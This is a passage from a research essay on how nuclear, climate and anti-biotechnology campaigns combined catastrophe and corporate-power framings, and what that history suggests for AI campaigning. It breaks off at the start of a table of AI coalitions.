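The treaty was one of several reasons that concern faded. Relations between the superpowers had improved after the Cuban missile crisis, so Boyer thinks people had some rational grounds for worrying less. Nuclear strategy also became a subject for specialists, and enthusiasm for nuclear power improved the atom's image. But the treaty removed the part of the danger that people could detect in their milk, which was radioactive fallout. Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, sees a recurring pattern in which governments make a concession, protest seems less urgent, and the coalition becomes hard to hold together. He thinks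 arms control has helped protect the arms race from political movements.

### What the Freeze won

Cortright recounts that the Freeze resolution grew from 16 lines to 152 in 15 months as members of Congress added qualifications. The original call for an immediate halt became a request that the president decide "when and how" to have one. During the House debate, Leon Panetta, a Democrat, said that hawks and doves alike could interpret the resolution however they wanted. The House passed the nonbinding resolution by 278 votes to 149 in May 1983, but the Senate rejected it.

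The movement had more influence on Reagan's language and diplomacy. His administration took office talking about prevailing in a nuclear war, but in 1984 he told Congress that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Cortright credits the Freeze with this change and notes that it came before Gorbachev took power. Cortright is a former leader of SANE and has an interest in that conclusion, but Meyer also thinks pressure from the movement brought arms control back, which later helped Gorbachev pursue his reforms. Reagan and Gorbachev later agreed on a treaty that abolished a whole category of missiles. Protest was one cause among several, and officials rarely admit that protesters changed their minds.

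Reagan's softer tone also made the movement seem less necessary. Military spending continued to rise, and NATO placed new missiles in Europe. Time reported that freeze measures were on the ballot in nine states in 1982 but only one in 1984.

The campaign against the MX missile achieved a more concrete result. The original plan was to build 200 missiles, each with up to ten warheads, and move them around 25,000 square miles of Utah and Nevada. Ranchers, environmentalists, Native American communities, taxpayers' groups and the Mormon Church opposed the plan, as did the arms control groups. They stopped the missiles from being based there, and lobbyists then helped persuade Congress to cut the number to 50.

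A rancher did not have to agree with a pacifist about capitalism or the Soviet Union to oppose the same missile. Members of the coalition made the same demand for different reasons, which avoided the problem that the Californian organisers faced. But members of such a coalition may want very different things next. Meyer gives the example of an earlier campaign against anti-missile systems. Some of its organisers saw it as a step towards ending the arms race, while others wanted to preserve the deterrent power of offensive weapons.

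After the Cold War, peace groups broadened their message. In *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction*, Marullo surveyed American groups in 1988 and 1992 and found that their focus had moved from a nuclear freeze towards cooperation among many countries and global interdependence. The movement was shrinking at the time, but the Soviet threat was also disappearing, so the broader message may have been a response to the decline rather than its cause.

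### The 2017 ban treaty

A later campaign concentrated on the suffering that nuclear weapons cause. Its supporters argued that no relief service could cope with the victims of a nuclear explosion, and that every country, including those without nuclear weapons, therefore had a right to a say. Laura Reed highlights the partnership between humanitarian organisations and sympathetic states. In July 2017, 122 countries voted at the United Nations to adopt a treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The treaty also requires its members to help people under their jurisdiction who have been harmed by nuclear use or testing.

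This framing combined a warning about catastrophe with a complaint about power, because a few governments were imposing the risk on everyone else. It suited an audience of governments, most of which have no nuclear weapons to give up. But no nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations, and a treaty binds only the countries that join it, so although the campaign changed international law, it did not remove any warheads.

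It also managed without a mass movement like the one in 1982. Harrington (2017) wrote that most citizens of countries with and without nuclear weapons probably view them negatively, but that only a small minority take part in efforts to abolish them.

### Fear and the belief that action can work

Benford identified four kinds of reason that disarmament activists gave for taking part: the danger was severe, it was urgent, action could succeed, and people had a duty to act. Stressing severity and urgency weakened the activists' own belief that action could succeed, but they kept going by talking more about duty, which doesn't depend on the chance of success.

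That may work for committed activists, but it is less likely to recruit someone who has never been to a meeting. *Scared stiff*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1986), argued that the movement's "bombing run" tactics had left many people numb, and recommended anger, love, hope and action instead. NTI's guide for nuclear risk campaigners (2025) similarly advises them to "express urgency with hope".

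In 1959 President Eisenhower's cabinet discussed *On the Beach*, a film in which the last survivors of a nuclear war wait to die. Eisenhower's head of civil defence complained that the film produced "a feeling of utter hopelessness" and so discouraged people from preparing for an attack.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton argued that people deaden their feelings to live with the threat of annihilation. This numbness cannot be the whole explanation for inaction because, as Boyer points out, activism rose in the 1950s, collapsed after 1963 and returned in the late 1970s, although the weapons were there throughout. Frightening messages seem to do less damage when people also have a specific demand that they think a government might accept, such as the test ban or the freeze.

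### How far the comparison with AI goes

The remedies that critics of nuclear weapons proposed usually served both of their arguments. Building fewer missiles reduced the risk of war and left more money for cities, even if voters disliked hearing both demands at once. But some remedies for loss of control of AI, such as secrecy or a single national project, would give more power to a few people. Supporters of an AI campaign that combines the two framings may therefore want incompatible laws, and a good slogan would not resolve that conflict.

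The disarmament groups also agreed that nuclear war would be a disaster and argued mostly about its causes, but people who warn about AI disagree about whether loss of control is a serious possibility. The MX campaign suggests that this disagreement need not prevent cooperation on a specific measure. For example, a trade union and a group that fears extinction could both support independent audits of AI companies, each for its own reasons.

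The technologies also differ in who owns them. Governments bought the missiles with public money, so Congress could cut the MX programme by refusing to pay for it. Private companies build most advanced AI, and many people use their products every day. To restrain those companies, legislators usually have to pass a new law, which is harder than withholding money.

The test ban is the closest parallel and the most worrying one for campaigners who, like Trippenbach and colleagues, hope to turn anger about everyday harms into protection against catastrophe. In 1963, anger about fallout led to a ban on the tests that caused it. A law that kept children away from chatbots could similarly satisfy much of the public while companies went on building more powerful systems. Campaigners can reduce that risk by asking for measures that address both everyday harms and catastrophe, such as testing before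 release, but legislators can still enact only the popular part.

The movement against nuclear weapons then took about 15 years to recover, and no nuclear war broke out in the meantime. If AI keeps improving quickly, a movement that lost its supporters for that long might return too late to affect how companies build the most dangerous systems.

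## Did adding justice to climate campaigns widen or narrow their support?

Climate campaigners have also combined a warning about catastrophe with a complaint about power. In the catastrophe framing, greenhouse gases endanger everyone, so governments must cut emissions fast. In the climate justice framing, rich countries and fossil fuel companies did most to cause the problem, and the people who contributed least to it suffer the worst effects. Supporters of this framing want those responsible to pay, and want workers and poor communities to gain from the switch to clean energy.

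The justice framing spread later. Parks, in *Framing environmental issues*, places environmental justice last in a series of themes that environmental movements have adopted, after conservation, peace and sustainable development. Della Porta and Parks (2013), in *Framing Prozesse in der Klimabewegung*, describe the climate movement's shift from "climate change" to "climate justice". The two framings conflicted openly in December 2009, when governments met in Copenhagen to negotiate a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions targets for rich countries.

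### The split in Copenhagen

Two large coalitions of campaigners took part. The Climate Action Network had brought together mainstream environmental organisations since the 1980s. Activists founded the other, Climate Justice Now!, at UN talks in Bali in 2007. It represented groups that cared more about development and global justice, as Busby explains in a review of political scientist Jennifer Hadden's book on the split.

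Hadden (2015), in the *Networks in Contention* chapter *Implications for Climate Change Politics*, finds that the network of campaigners became larger, more diverse and more divided as the summit approached. The variety of groups supported a wider range of tactics, and protest around the UN climate talks grew more than it ever had before. In the book's opening chapter, she describes some activists gathering in front of the conference venue while others marched separately, about half a mile away, under banners reading "change the system, not the climate". A few marchers smashed windows, and the police arrested more than 700 people that morning. Routledge, in *Climate Justice and the Scale of Contentious Politics*, writes that activists also held an alternative conference, the Klimaforum, which put forward a radical climate justice agenda.

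The justice framing therefore seems to have attracted new groups, as Gerhards and Rucht's hypothesis predicts, but not to have united them with the old ones. Governments in Copenhagen reached no meaningful decision on cutting emissions. The split among campaigners was probably not the main reason, since governments had their own disputes over who should bear the cost.

Ordinary marchers may have cared less about the division than organisers did. Researchers surveyed people at three climate demonstrations and found that many sympathised with the global justice movement. However, they saw little sign of a distinct climate justice framing among them. Some wanted to change the economic system, while others stressed what individuals could do.

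### What catastrophe messages achieve

*Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) concluded from two studies of climate images that fear gets people's attention but often fails to involve them. People engaged most with unthreatening pictures that related to their everyday concerns.

Later research on images broadly agrees, with one exception. *Engaging with Climate Change Imagery* (O'Neill, 2017) reviews a study of how Americans, Britons and Australians responded to newspaper pictures. Pictures of floods, melting ice and cracked earth made climate change seem important but left people feeling they could do little about it. A repeat of the study in Germany, Switzerland and Austria had similar results. But in a large American experiment by Hart and Feldman, adding a picture of a flood to mock news stories had neither effect.

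Pictures of politicians and business leaders made the issue seem unimportant and left people feeling powerless. Campaigners who want to illustrate corporate power with pictures of individuals might take this as a warning, although these were ordinary news photographs, without any accusation against the people in them.

The claim that catastrophe messages can backfire draws heavily on two small experiments by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer. In the first, 97 students read a news article about global warming. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and the rest read one that ended with possible solutions, such as technology that could reduce emissions. Students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical about global warming, especially if they believed strongly that the world is just, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About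 Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*.

The second experiment had 45 participants. Half first unscrambled sentences about justice, which was meant to strengthen their belief in a just world. All then watched a video in which global warming put innocent children in danger. The group given the justice sentences became more sceptical about global warming and less willing to reduce their own emissions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Global Warming Warnings Can Backfire*. Willer argued that such a disaster conflicts with people's sense that the world is safe and fair, so they doubt the evidence for it.

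In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), Feinberg, Willer and two colleagues described the pair's original experiments as too small to be reliable and proposed repeating them with 6,860 people. Other famous findings have also weakened. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) found limited evidence in five replication studies with 3,216 people that three highly cited messages persuade anyone. It then tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. Six had statistically significant effects, though even a small effect can be significant in a sample that large.

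A test in 63 countries shows more clearly what catastrophe messages can and cannot do. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people to one of 11 short exercises or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One exercise was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. Afterwards, participants did four things:

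- They rated their belief in climate change.
- They rated their support for climate policies.
- They said whether they would share a fact about diet and emissions on social media.
- They could work through up to eight pages of a tedious number-screening task, and each page they finished paid for a real tree.

The doom message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other exercise, and it worked even on people who mostly doubted climate change. But it reduced tree planting, and it lowered support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low or moderate. Other exercises did slightly better on belief and policy support. Making climate change feel closer raised belief by 2.3 points out of 100, and writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support by 2.6 points.

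Tiredness may explain part of the fall in tree planting, because the exercises that reduced planting also took the longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for how long each exercise took, five exercises increased tree planting, but the doom message did not. They suggest that reminding people of an enormous problem may also make planting a tree seem futile.

The doom message therefore helped with the easiest action but not with the one that took effort. AI campaigners face a similar gap, since far more people say they would sign a petition than sign one. None of the 11 exercises presented climate change as an injustice, so the test can't show whether a justice message would have worked better.

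### Giving people a different reason

Campaigners can also keep a policy the same and change the reason they give for it. *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) tested this in two experiments with 1,664 Americans. Participants read texts that justified climate policy by its effect on climate risks, the economy, communities or public health. The economic text most resembles the campaigns that promise green jobs.

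The reason given made no consistent difference to people's support for policies, their plans for their own behaviour or their willingness to act as environmentally minded citizens. It made no reliable difference among climate sceptics either. Bernauer and McGrath think most people have already heard so many arguments about the climate that one more text changes little. They expect larger effects among people who know little about the subject or have weak views. Many people may still know little about AI or have weak views on it, so early messages about AI could have more effect than these results suggest.

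Bernauer and McGrath advise governments to keep climate risk as the main justification. They argue that money and public attention are limited, so promoting other benefits could weaken a case that scientists and governments have spent decades building. Their experiments did not test this version of the crowding-out argument. The pandemic studies suggest that attention is limited, even if worry is not.

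### Adding other policies

Policy bundling goes further than a new justification because it adds other measures to the proposal. Opponents of climate policy can also appeal to fairness, and Stokes and Mildenberger (2020) see bundling as a way to answer them. They expect fossil fuel companies to say that any climate policy hurts people on low and middle incomes, and say governments can respond by designing policies that offset the cost.

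In 2020 Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes published an experiment in which adding economic and social measures raised Americans' support for climate policy. Stokes and Mildenberger wrote that year that their research had found broader support "even among Republicans". But Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, report that support in that experiment rose among Democrats and did not change among Republicans. If so, bundling widened support overall without gaining support from Republicans.

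Marshall and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,521 Americans, half liberals and half conservatives, in August and September 2021. Everyone rated four climate policies: a carbon tax that returns the money to taxpayers, research funding, tax incentives for renewable energy, and a requirement for cleaner electricity. A control group saw these policies alone, while the other groups saw each one paired with another measure.

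The table shows the results on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support). The last two columns leave out people who called themselves only "somewhat" liberal or conservative.

| Added measure | Change in average support | Liberals' support | Conservatives' support |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Infrastructure | −0.01 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
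| Social justice | −0.05 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Pause in new environmental regulations | −0.08 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

The scale has four steps, so a fall of 0.05 equals about 15 people in every 100 moving down one step, for example from slight support to slight opposition. Social justice measures put off conservatives, including moderate ones, and didn't noticeably increase support among liberals. The pause in regulations was meant to attract conservatives but put off liberals instead. Leaf Van Boven, one of the researchers, explained in UC Santa Barbara's *Climate change policies lose popularity* that people react more strongly to policies they dislike than to policies they like.

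This experiment tested two different kinds of "justice" measure. The redistribution group saw proposals such as higher taxes on households earning over $400,000, a public health insurance option or unionised clean energy jobs. The social justice group saw proposals to create a commission to monitor how policies affect disadvantaged groups, or to reserve at least a quarter of infrastructure contracts for businesses owned by women or racial minorities. Only the social justice proposals reduced support. Matt Burgess, another of the researchers, suggested that this is because the average American is economically liberal but socially conservative.

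The results of the two bundling experiments are closer than their headlines suggest. Neither found that economic measures reduced support among conservatives. They differ on whether such measures increase anyone's support, though the 2021 experiment's margin of error allows for an average gain of up to about 0.04. For AI campaigners, the difference between the two kinds of justice may matter more. That difference is consistent with the Clearer Thinking survey, in which Americans who were more conservative worried less about discrimination but no less about concentration of power.

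Adding compensation for costs may be safer than adding a separate cause. Fesenfeld (2022), in *Effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy*, cites a growing literature in which packages that combine costly measures with compensation gained support across ideological groups. Engstrom (2026) also cites studies in which people liked carbon taxes better when the government returned the money to the public or used it to help vulnerable households. But these studies mostly measured reactions to proposals. *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support* (2022) used surveys about existing rebate schemes and found that the schemes had had limited political impact. People may be less likely to notice a rebate when they receive it than when a survey describes it.

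### The Green New Deal

The Green New Deal resolution, which Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ed Markey introduced in Congress in February 2019, combined the two climate framings. It called climate change an "existential threat". Common Dreams (2020) summarised its proposal as a ten-year shift to clean energy that would create millions of well-paid jobs and protect workers and the communities most exposed to harm.

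The Green New Deal began with broad support. In December 2018, researchers at Yale and George Mason universities described it to American voters without mentioning the Democrats who were promoting it. Most had never heard of it, and nearly two thirds of Republicans approved. Republican politicians and conservative media then attacked the plan, and the Senate voted 57 to 0 against taking it up, with most Democrats refusing to vote either way. By April 2019, fewer than half of Republicans supported it, while Democrats still overwhelmingly did.

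The plan's contents can't fully explain this fall, because many Republicans had approved of a description that included jobs and clean energy. Learning who supported the plan probably mattered more. Marshall and colleagues deliberately removed party labels from their questions and also left out costs, so their results show how people judge a bundle before politicians have fought over it. The current agreement between Democrats and Republicans in polls on AI regulation may be similarly fragile, since even a narrow bill can become polarised once one party adopts it.

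### Loss and damage

At the UN, the justice framing had a more favourable audience. "Loss and damage" means harm from climate change that people cannot prevent or adapt to, such as the loss of an island to the sea. Small island states first raised the subject in 1991, but rich countries feared having to pay compensation.

Bentley Allan and Jennifer Hadden argue that campaign groups helped get loss and damage into the 2015 Paris Agreement by presenting it as a matter of justice. The agreement gives the subject its own article, but in an accompanying decision governments specified that the article provides no basis for "any liability or compensation". Campaigners therefore won recognition of the problem without the remedy that the justice framing implies. In 2022 governments agreed to create a fund for loss and damage, and by the end of 2023 countries had voluntarily pledged roughly $700 million.

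Vulnerable countries had demanded action for more than two decades, so the effect of the campaigners' framing is hard to separate from the effect of the countries' own bargaining. But those countries gave the framing an advantage it lacks in American politics, because they had seats in the negotiations and UN climate talks normally proceed by consensus. The campaign to ban nuclear weapons also benefited from the support of governments that bore a risk others had created. Countries without leading AI companies might respond in the same way to a warning about concentrated power, though they could find it just as hard to get money or binding promises from the countries that have those companies.

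### The Inflation Reduction Act

In August 2022 the US Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the country's largest investment in clean energy until then. The law combined tax credits for clean energy with lower drug prices and health insurance subsidies. It also offered larger credits to companies that paid good wages or built in areas that had depended on fossil fuels.

The law's passage was a success for bundling, but mainly as a way to win legislators' votes. No Republican voted for the law, so Democrats needed all their senators. Marshall and colleagues note that it included provisions for oil and gas producers to win over moderate Democrats such as Joe Manchin. Those provisions had little to do with justice, and many climate justice groups opposed them. The law therefore provides little evidence that a justice framing built public support, even though its economic measures resembled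 those in the bundling experiments.

Supporters also hoped that jobs and factories would protect the law, since much of the investment went to Republican districts. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leadership not to repeal all of its energy tax credits. But in July 2025 Congress ended or shortened many of them, and only two House Republicans voted against the bill. Buyers of electric cars lost their credit that September, and new wind and solar projects faced earlier deadlines. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and battery storage lasted longer.

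Local benefits may have saved some of the credits, but they did not make Republicans defend the law as a whole. The repeal bill also extended tax cuts that nearly all Republicans wanted, so a member who valued a battery factory at home would have had to vote against those cuts to protect every credit.

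## What became of arguments about corporate control in the fight over biotechnology?

Nuclear and climate campaigners could mostly decide whether to talk about power as well as catastrophe, but opponents of genetic engineering had less choice. The conferences, regulators and trade panels that handled the technology usually dealt only with its safety, so people who objected to its ownership had to make their case elsewhere or restate it as a worry about safety.

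### The Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague warned him that the altered bacteria could spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and other leading scientists asked researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments until they knew more about the hazards.

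They met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes the meeting day by day. Berg settled the final list of about 150 participants, nearly all molecular biologists, and 16 journalists attended. The scientists argued about containment through secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. On the last morning, only four or five people voted against a statement that let most work resume under safeguards. The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

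The organisers knew that many participants were worried about biological weapons. But they feared alarmist reactions and ruled the subject out on the grounds that a 1972 convention already covered it, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). The Soviet Union had signed that convention but was planning secret weapons work with recombinant DNA.

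The conference did not deal with money either. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and Berg knew about it (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Herbert Boyer, one of the technique's inventors, attended the conference and co-founded the company Genentech the next year. Another participant later complained that the meeting had done almost nothing about the effects of "big-business-driven biotechnology" on universities and society. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone. Participants received copies on the third day but never formally discussed it.

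Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha criticise this approach in *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, arguing that scientists narrowed the question to the risks they knew best and left everyone else to defer to them. Nobody at Asilomar considered the deliberate release of modified organisms, or what patents might mean for farmers. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy "in private". Jasanoff and her co-authors see the later fight over modified crops as an attempt by citizens to reopen all the questions the scientists at Asilomar had excluded.

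*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) reports that Berg thought the Asilomar conference had succeeded because it dealt with plausible risks that experts could do something about. In 2000, many of its leaders returned to Asilomar with historians, ethicists and officials. According to *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015), they agreed that the original meeting had worked only because the organisers limited it to safety. They also concluded that the model no longer suited a field with such strong commercial interests.

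An anniversary meeting in 2025 had a much broader agenda. Some 300 people from 25 countries discussed bioweapons, AI and other subjects, and published 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only 10% of them. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) notes that nobody who signed an entreaty promised to do anything, so regulators had no commitment to turn into rules. The broad agenda probably made agreement harder, but the scientists of 1975 also had a moratorium they wanted to end and a funder ready to enforce whatever they agreed.

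### The dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976 people outside science did get a say. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA work at the second-strictest level of containment in Cambridge, one of the most densely populated US cities. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had often picked fights with the university, held public hearings on the plan. In July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also appointed a review board that included clerical workers, physicians and leaders of neighbourhood organisations.

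The council could do this because Massachusetts cities had broad powers to stop threats to public health (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). Those powers also shaped what the board could consider. In January 1977 the board reported that the "philosophical issues" raised by genetic engineering were outside its charge, and recommended safeguards stricter than the NIH's. The council adopted them and rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). The board was made up of ordinary residents, yet it kept to safety just as the scientists had, which suggests that a body's legal powers can matter as much as who sits on it.

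The local rules turned out to suit business. In 1982 a technician at the biotechnology company Biogen poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink while the firm was negotiating with Cambridge over a larger plant. Biogen's president ended up sampling sewer water and answering pointed questions from officials. But Scheffler finds that companies came to prefer towns with clear rules, because in a town without them sudden opposition could threaten their investment. By 2024, 90 communities in Greater Boston had adopted such rules, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies.

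### Why the campaign against modified crops did better in Europe

Arguments about ownership became more prominent when genetically modified (GM) crops went on sale in the 1990s. Monsanto, the American company that led the industry, patented its seeds and made farmers agree not to save their harvest for replanting. Opponents could accuse the same company of endangering food, the countryside and farmers' independence, which made it easy to link these concerns in a single campaign, a process known as frame bridging.

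FoodAnthropology's *Fighting for the Future of Food*, a review of a book by the sociologists Rachel Schurman and William Munro, describes how activists from anti-war, anti-corporate and environmental movements came together over biotechnology. In Western Europe they campaigned on food safety, health and citizens' right to decide. In Heller's (2013) words, the French farmers' union Confédération Paysanne moved its campaign "from Risk to Globalization".

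The movement against biotechnology began in the United States in the 1970s, according to *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* (Schurman and Munro, 2006). Yet in the late 1990s British campaigners effectively closed their country's market for GM food, while American campaigners had a negligible impact, Schurman and Munro write in *Targeting capital*. They attribute the difference partly to how the food industry worked in each country. A few supermarket chains sold much of Britain's food, often under their own names, and a chain that dropped GM ingredients could win customers from the others. Iceland did so in 1998, and its larger rivals soon followed. American food culture put more weight on price and convenience, according to the blogger duniayanu's notes on the article (2017). By 2017, 94% of American soybeans and 93% of American maize were GM.

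British campaigners therefore didn't have to persuade a regulator that GM food was dangerous. A supermarket loses the sale whether a customer fears the food or dislikes Monsanto. For the same reason, their success doesn't show which part of the message worked.

### The World Trade Organization ruling

Governments that kept GM crops out had to defend their decisions on narrower grounds at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO that the EU had stopped approving GM products in October 1998 and that some member states had banned products the EU had already approved, according to ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*. The case mainly concerned the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which lets countries protect themselves against risks in these areas but requires them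 to base their measures on a scientific risk assessment.

In September 2006 a WTO panel ruled against the EU because its halt in approvals had caused "undue delay", and found the same fault in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined. It also ruled against the national bans because the countries had not based them on proper risk assessments (University of Reading, *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006*, 2006). WTO rules allow provisional measures when there is too little evidence to assess a risk, but the panel saw no sign that this was the case.

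IELP Blog's *Peter Van den Bossche on Biotech* (2006) explains that the panel did not decide whether GM food was safe, and that it required the EU to finish its approval procedures but not to approve anything. The complainants had not challenged the EU's biosafety law itself, according to Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*. The academic commentary *European Communities* says a later appeal decision in another case probably weakened the ruling as a precedent.

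Still, a government could not have used this agreement to justify keeping out a crop because one company controlled the seed, since a monopoly is not a disease or a toxin. The EU did not make that argument. It defended its right to allow GM products onto the market only after carefully assessing their risks, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

Since a 2015 reform, EU member states have been able to restrict the growing of GM crops for reasons other than safety, including farm policy and social and economic effects. More than half soon did so, although the reform does not cover imports.

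### Political objections in the language of safety

The British sociologist Brian Wynne has argued for decades that officials misunderstood what people disliked about GM crops. *Creating Public Alienation* (Wynne, 2001) criticises them for sorting objections into claims about risk, which scientists could check, and ethical feelings, which officials treated as a private matter. Questions about who would benefit, who would be in control and what scientists might have missed fitted neither category. People who wanted officials to listen therefore had to talk about risk, and officials could then dismiss them for getting the science wrong.

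Wynne had seen this himself on the steering group of an official British dialogue on GM food, from which he resigned in 2010. The organisers had assured him that it would deal with how to feed the world in the long run, with GM crops as one small possibility, but Wynne (2012) recalled in *Prof Wynne on GM public attitudes survey* that it kept shrinking to "GM or not?". Levidow (2022) describes a 2003 British dialogue as "policing boundaries". Wynne also told King (2013), in *Brian Wynne*, that promoters of GM crops had contradicted themselves from the start, because their main story was about feeding the hungry while most of the first commercial crops helped large farms control weeds and insects.

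Wynne's argument is hard to test. Someone who says that GM food is unsafe may be translating a political objection or may simply believe it, and a survey with questions only about risk cannot distinguish the two. Believing GM food unsafe was understandable in Britain, because the government had spent years assuring the public that beef was safe before admitting in 1996 that beef from cattle with "mad cow" disease had probably killed people. If Wynne is right, though, arguing in terms of safety hurts campaigners, because the dispute looks settled once scientists answer the safety claim, even though nobody has discussed who owns the seeds.

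### Did strict safety rules help the largest firms?

While governments argued about safety, the seed industry became more concentrated. In 2017 and 2018, Dow merged with DuPont, ChemChina bought Syngenta, and Bayer bought Monsanto. Bayer and Corteva (which came out of the Dow–DuPont merger) together accounted for more than half of American retail sales of maize, soybean and cotton seed in 2018–20, according to the US Department of Agriculture. *Concentration in Seeds Markets* (2018) reports that concentration varies widely between crops and countries but is typically higher for GM technology.

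Some critics of regulation blame safety rules for concentrating the industry, for the same reason that a flat licensing cost would favour the largest AI companies. A 2011 survey by the consultancy Phillips McDougall, for the industry association CropLife International, put the average cost of bringing a new GM trait to market at $136 million. About $35 million of that went on regulatory tests and registration. The other $101 million, mostly for research and development, would favour large firms even if approval were free.

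But this average comes from large companies and is weak evidence about the projects that approval costs prevent. Suppose a university could develop a virus-resistant vegetable for $5 million. A regulatory bill of even $10 million would triple the cost of a crop that only a few thousand farmers might grow. All About Feed's *Merger wave* reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also accepts that regulation can unintentionally keep new firms out.

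The OECD's *Concentration in Seed Markets* gives two main causes of consolidation. High fixed costs, especially for research, encourage firms in the same business to merge, and companies gain from selling seed, GM traits and pesticides together. Patents made those traits more valuable to own. In 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a bacterium engineered by Ananda Chakrabarty of General Electric, who had attended the Asilomar conference five years earlier.

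The United States is a rough test of the regulatory explanation. The Reagan administration regulated GM products under existing laws instead of a new law for genetic engineering, and the American GM seed market still became highly concentrated. The test is imperfect because American companies also need approval in countries that import the crops, so strict rules abroad raise their costs too. Approval costs probably added to the concentration, but patents, research costs and mergers seem to explain more of it.

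Competition authorities, whose job was to consider the size of these companies, made Bayer sell nearly all of its existing seed business to BASF before it could buy Monsanto, Seed World reported. But they looked mainly at prices and innovation. Koen Deconinck of the OECD found no evidence that more concentrated seed markets had higher prices or less innovation, according to the Genetic Literacy Project, a website that favours GM crops. His finding is a reason to doubt some predictions about the mergers, but it doesn't address a farmer's objection to depending on one supplier, whatever the price.

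### The cost of exaggerated warnings

Supporters of GM crops reply that exaggerated safety warnings also did harm. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. By then, fear of GM crops had affected policy in poor countries. In 2002, for example, Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a food shortage, partly because of health concerns.

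The best-known case is Golden Rice, which scientists modified to provide vitamin A. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade because approval of the rice was delayed. They assumed that the rice would otherwise have been ready and that people would have eaten it, but breeders also had trouble producing varieties that yielded well.

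Publicly funded researchers developed Golden Rice, and the companies with relevant patents agreed to let poor farmers use it royalty-free. The objection to corporate control was therefore weaker for Golden Rice than for Monsanto's crops, but the safety objection applied to both. Campaigners who use safety arguments against a powerful company can also stop projects that would have reduced its power, because a public laboratory is less able than a large company to afford long delays.

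### How far the parallel with AI goes

Blue and Hogan compare Asilomar with AI governance. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held an invitation-only conference at the same site. The conference produced 23 voluntary principles for AI, which the institute cited in its 2023 pause letter. Blue and Hogan argue that the process promoted longtermism, restricted the public's role and strengthened the industry's control over AI policy.

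The comparison holds for who took part, but less well for what they discussed. The 2017 principles called for widely shared prosperity, warned against an arms race in autonomous weapons, and said that superintelligence should benefit all humanity rather than one state or organisation. The organisers in 1975 left such subjects out. But the NIH turned the 1975 statement into rules, while the AI principles were not binding.

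AI laws that recognise only certain harms are a closer parallel. If a law allowed a regulator to act only on models that could cause mass casualties or escape human control, the regulator could not act on an objection that one company owns too much computing power. Campaigners would then have a reason to present worries about corporate power as worries about safety, and a company whose model passed the safety tests could say it had answered them.

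AI differs from biotechnology in ways that make this problem less severe. Auditors can check an AI model for secret loyalties to its owner as well as for misalignment, whereas testing a seed reveals nothing about who controls the company that sells it. The safety of AI is also less settled. None of the hazards scientists had debated at Asilomar appeared in the next 15 years, as Fredrickson acknowledged, but companies already report AI models that are hard to contain. Campaigners against corporate power who support AI safety rules may therefore get real protection from them, even if the rules do not address ownership. Legislators can also still add concentrated power to the harms an AI law covers, much as the EU in 2015 let its members consider the economic effects of GM crops.

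## Which coalitions have the two framings built in AI politics?

Most alliances over AI since 2025 have formed to stop something, and their members have often disagreed about why it was bad. Similarly, people in Europe who feared GM food and people who disliked Monsanto could work together because both wanted the same products off the shelves.

| Alliance | Main members | Shared demand | Framings | How long it has lasted |
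|---|---|---|---|---|
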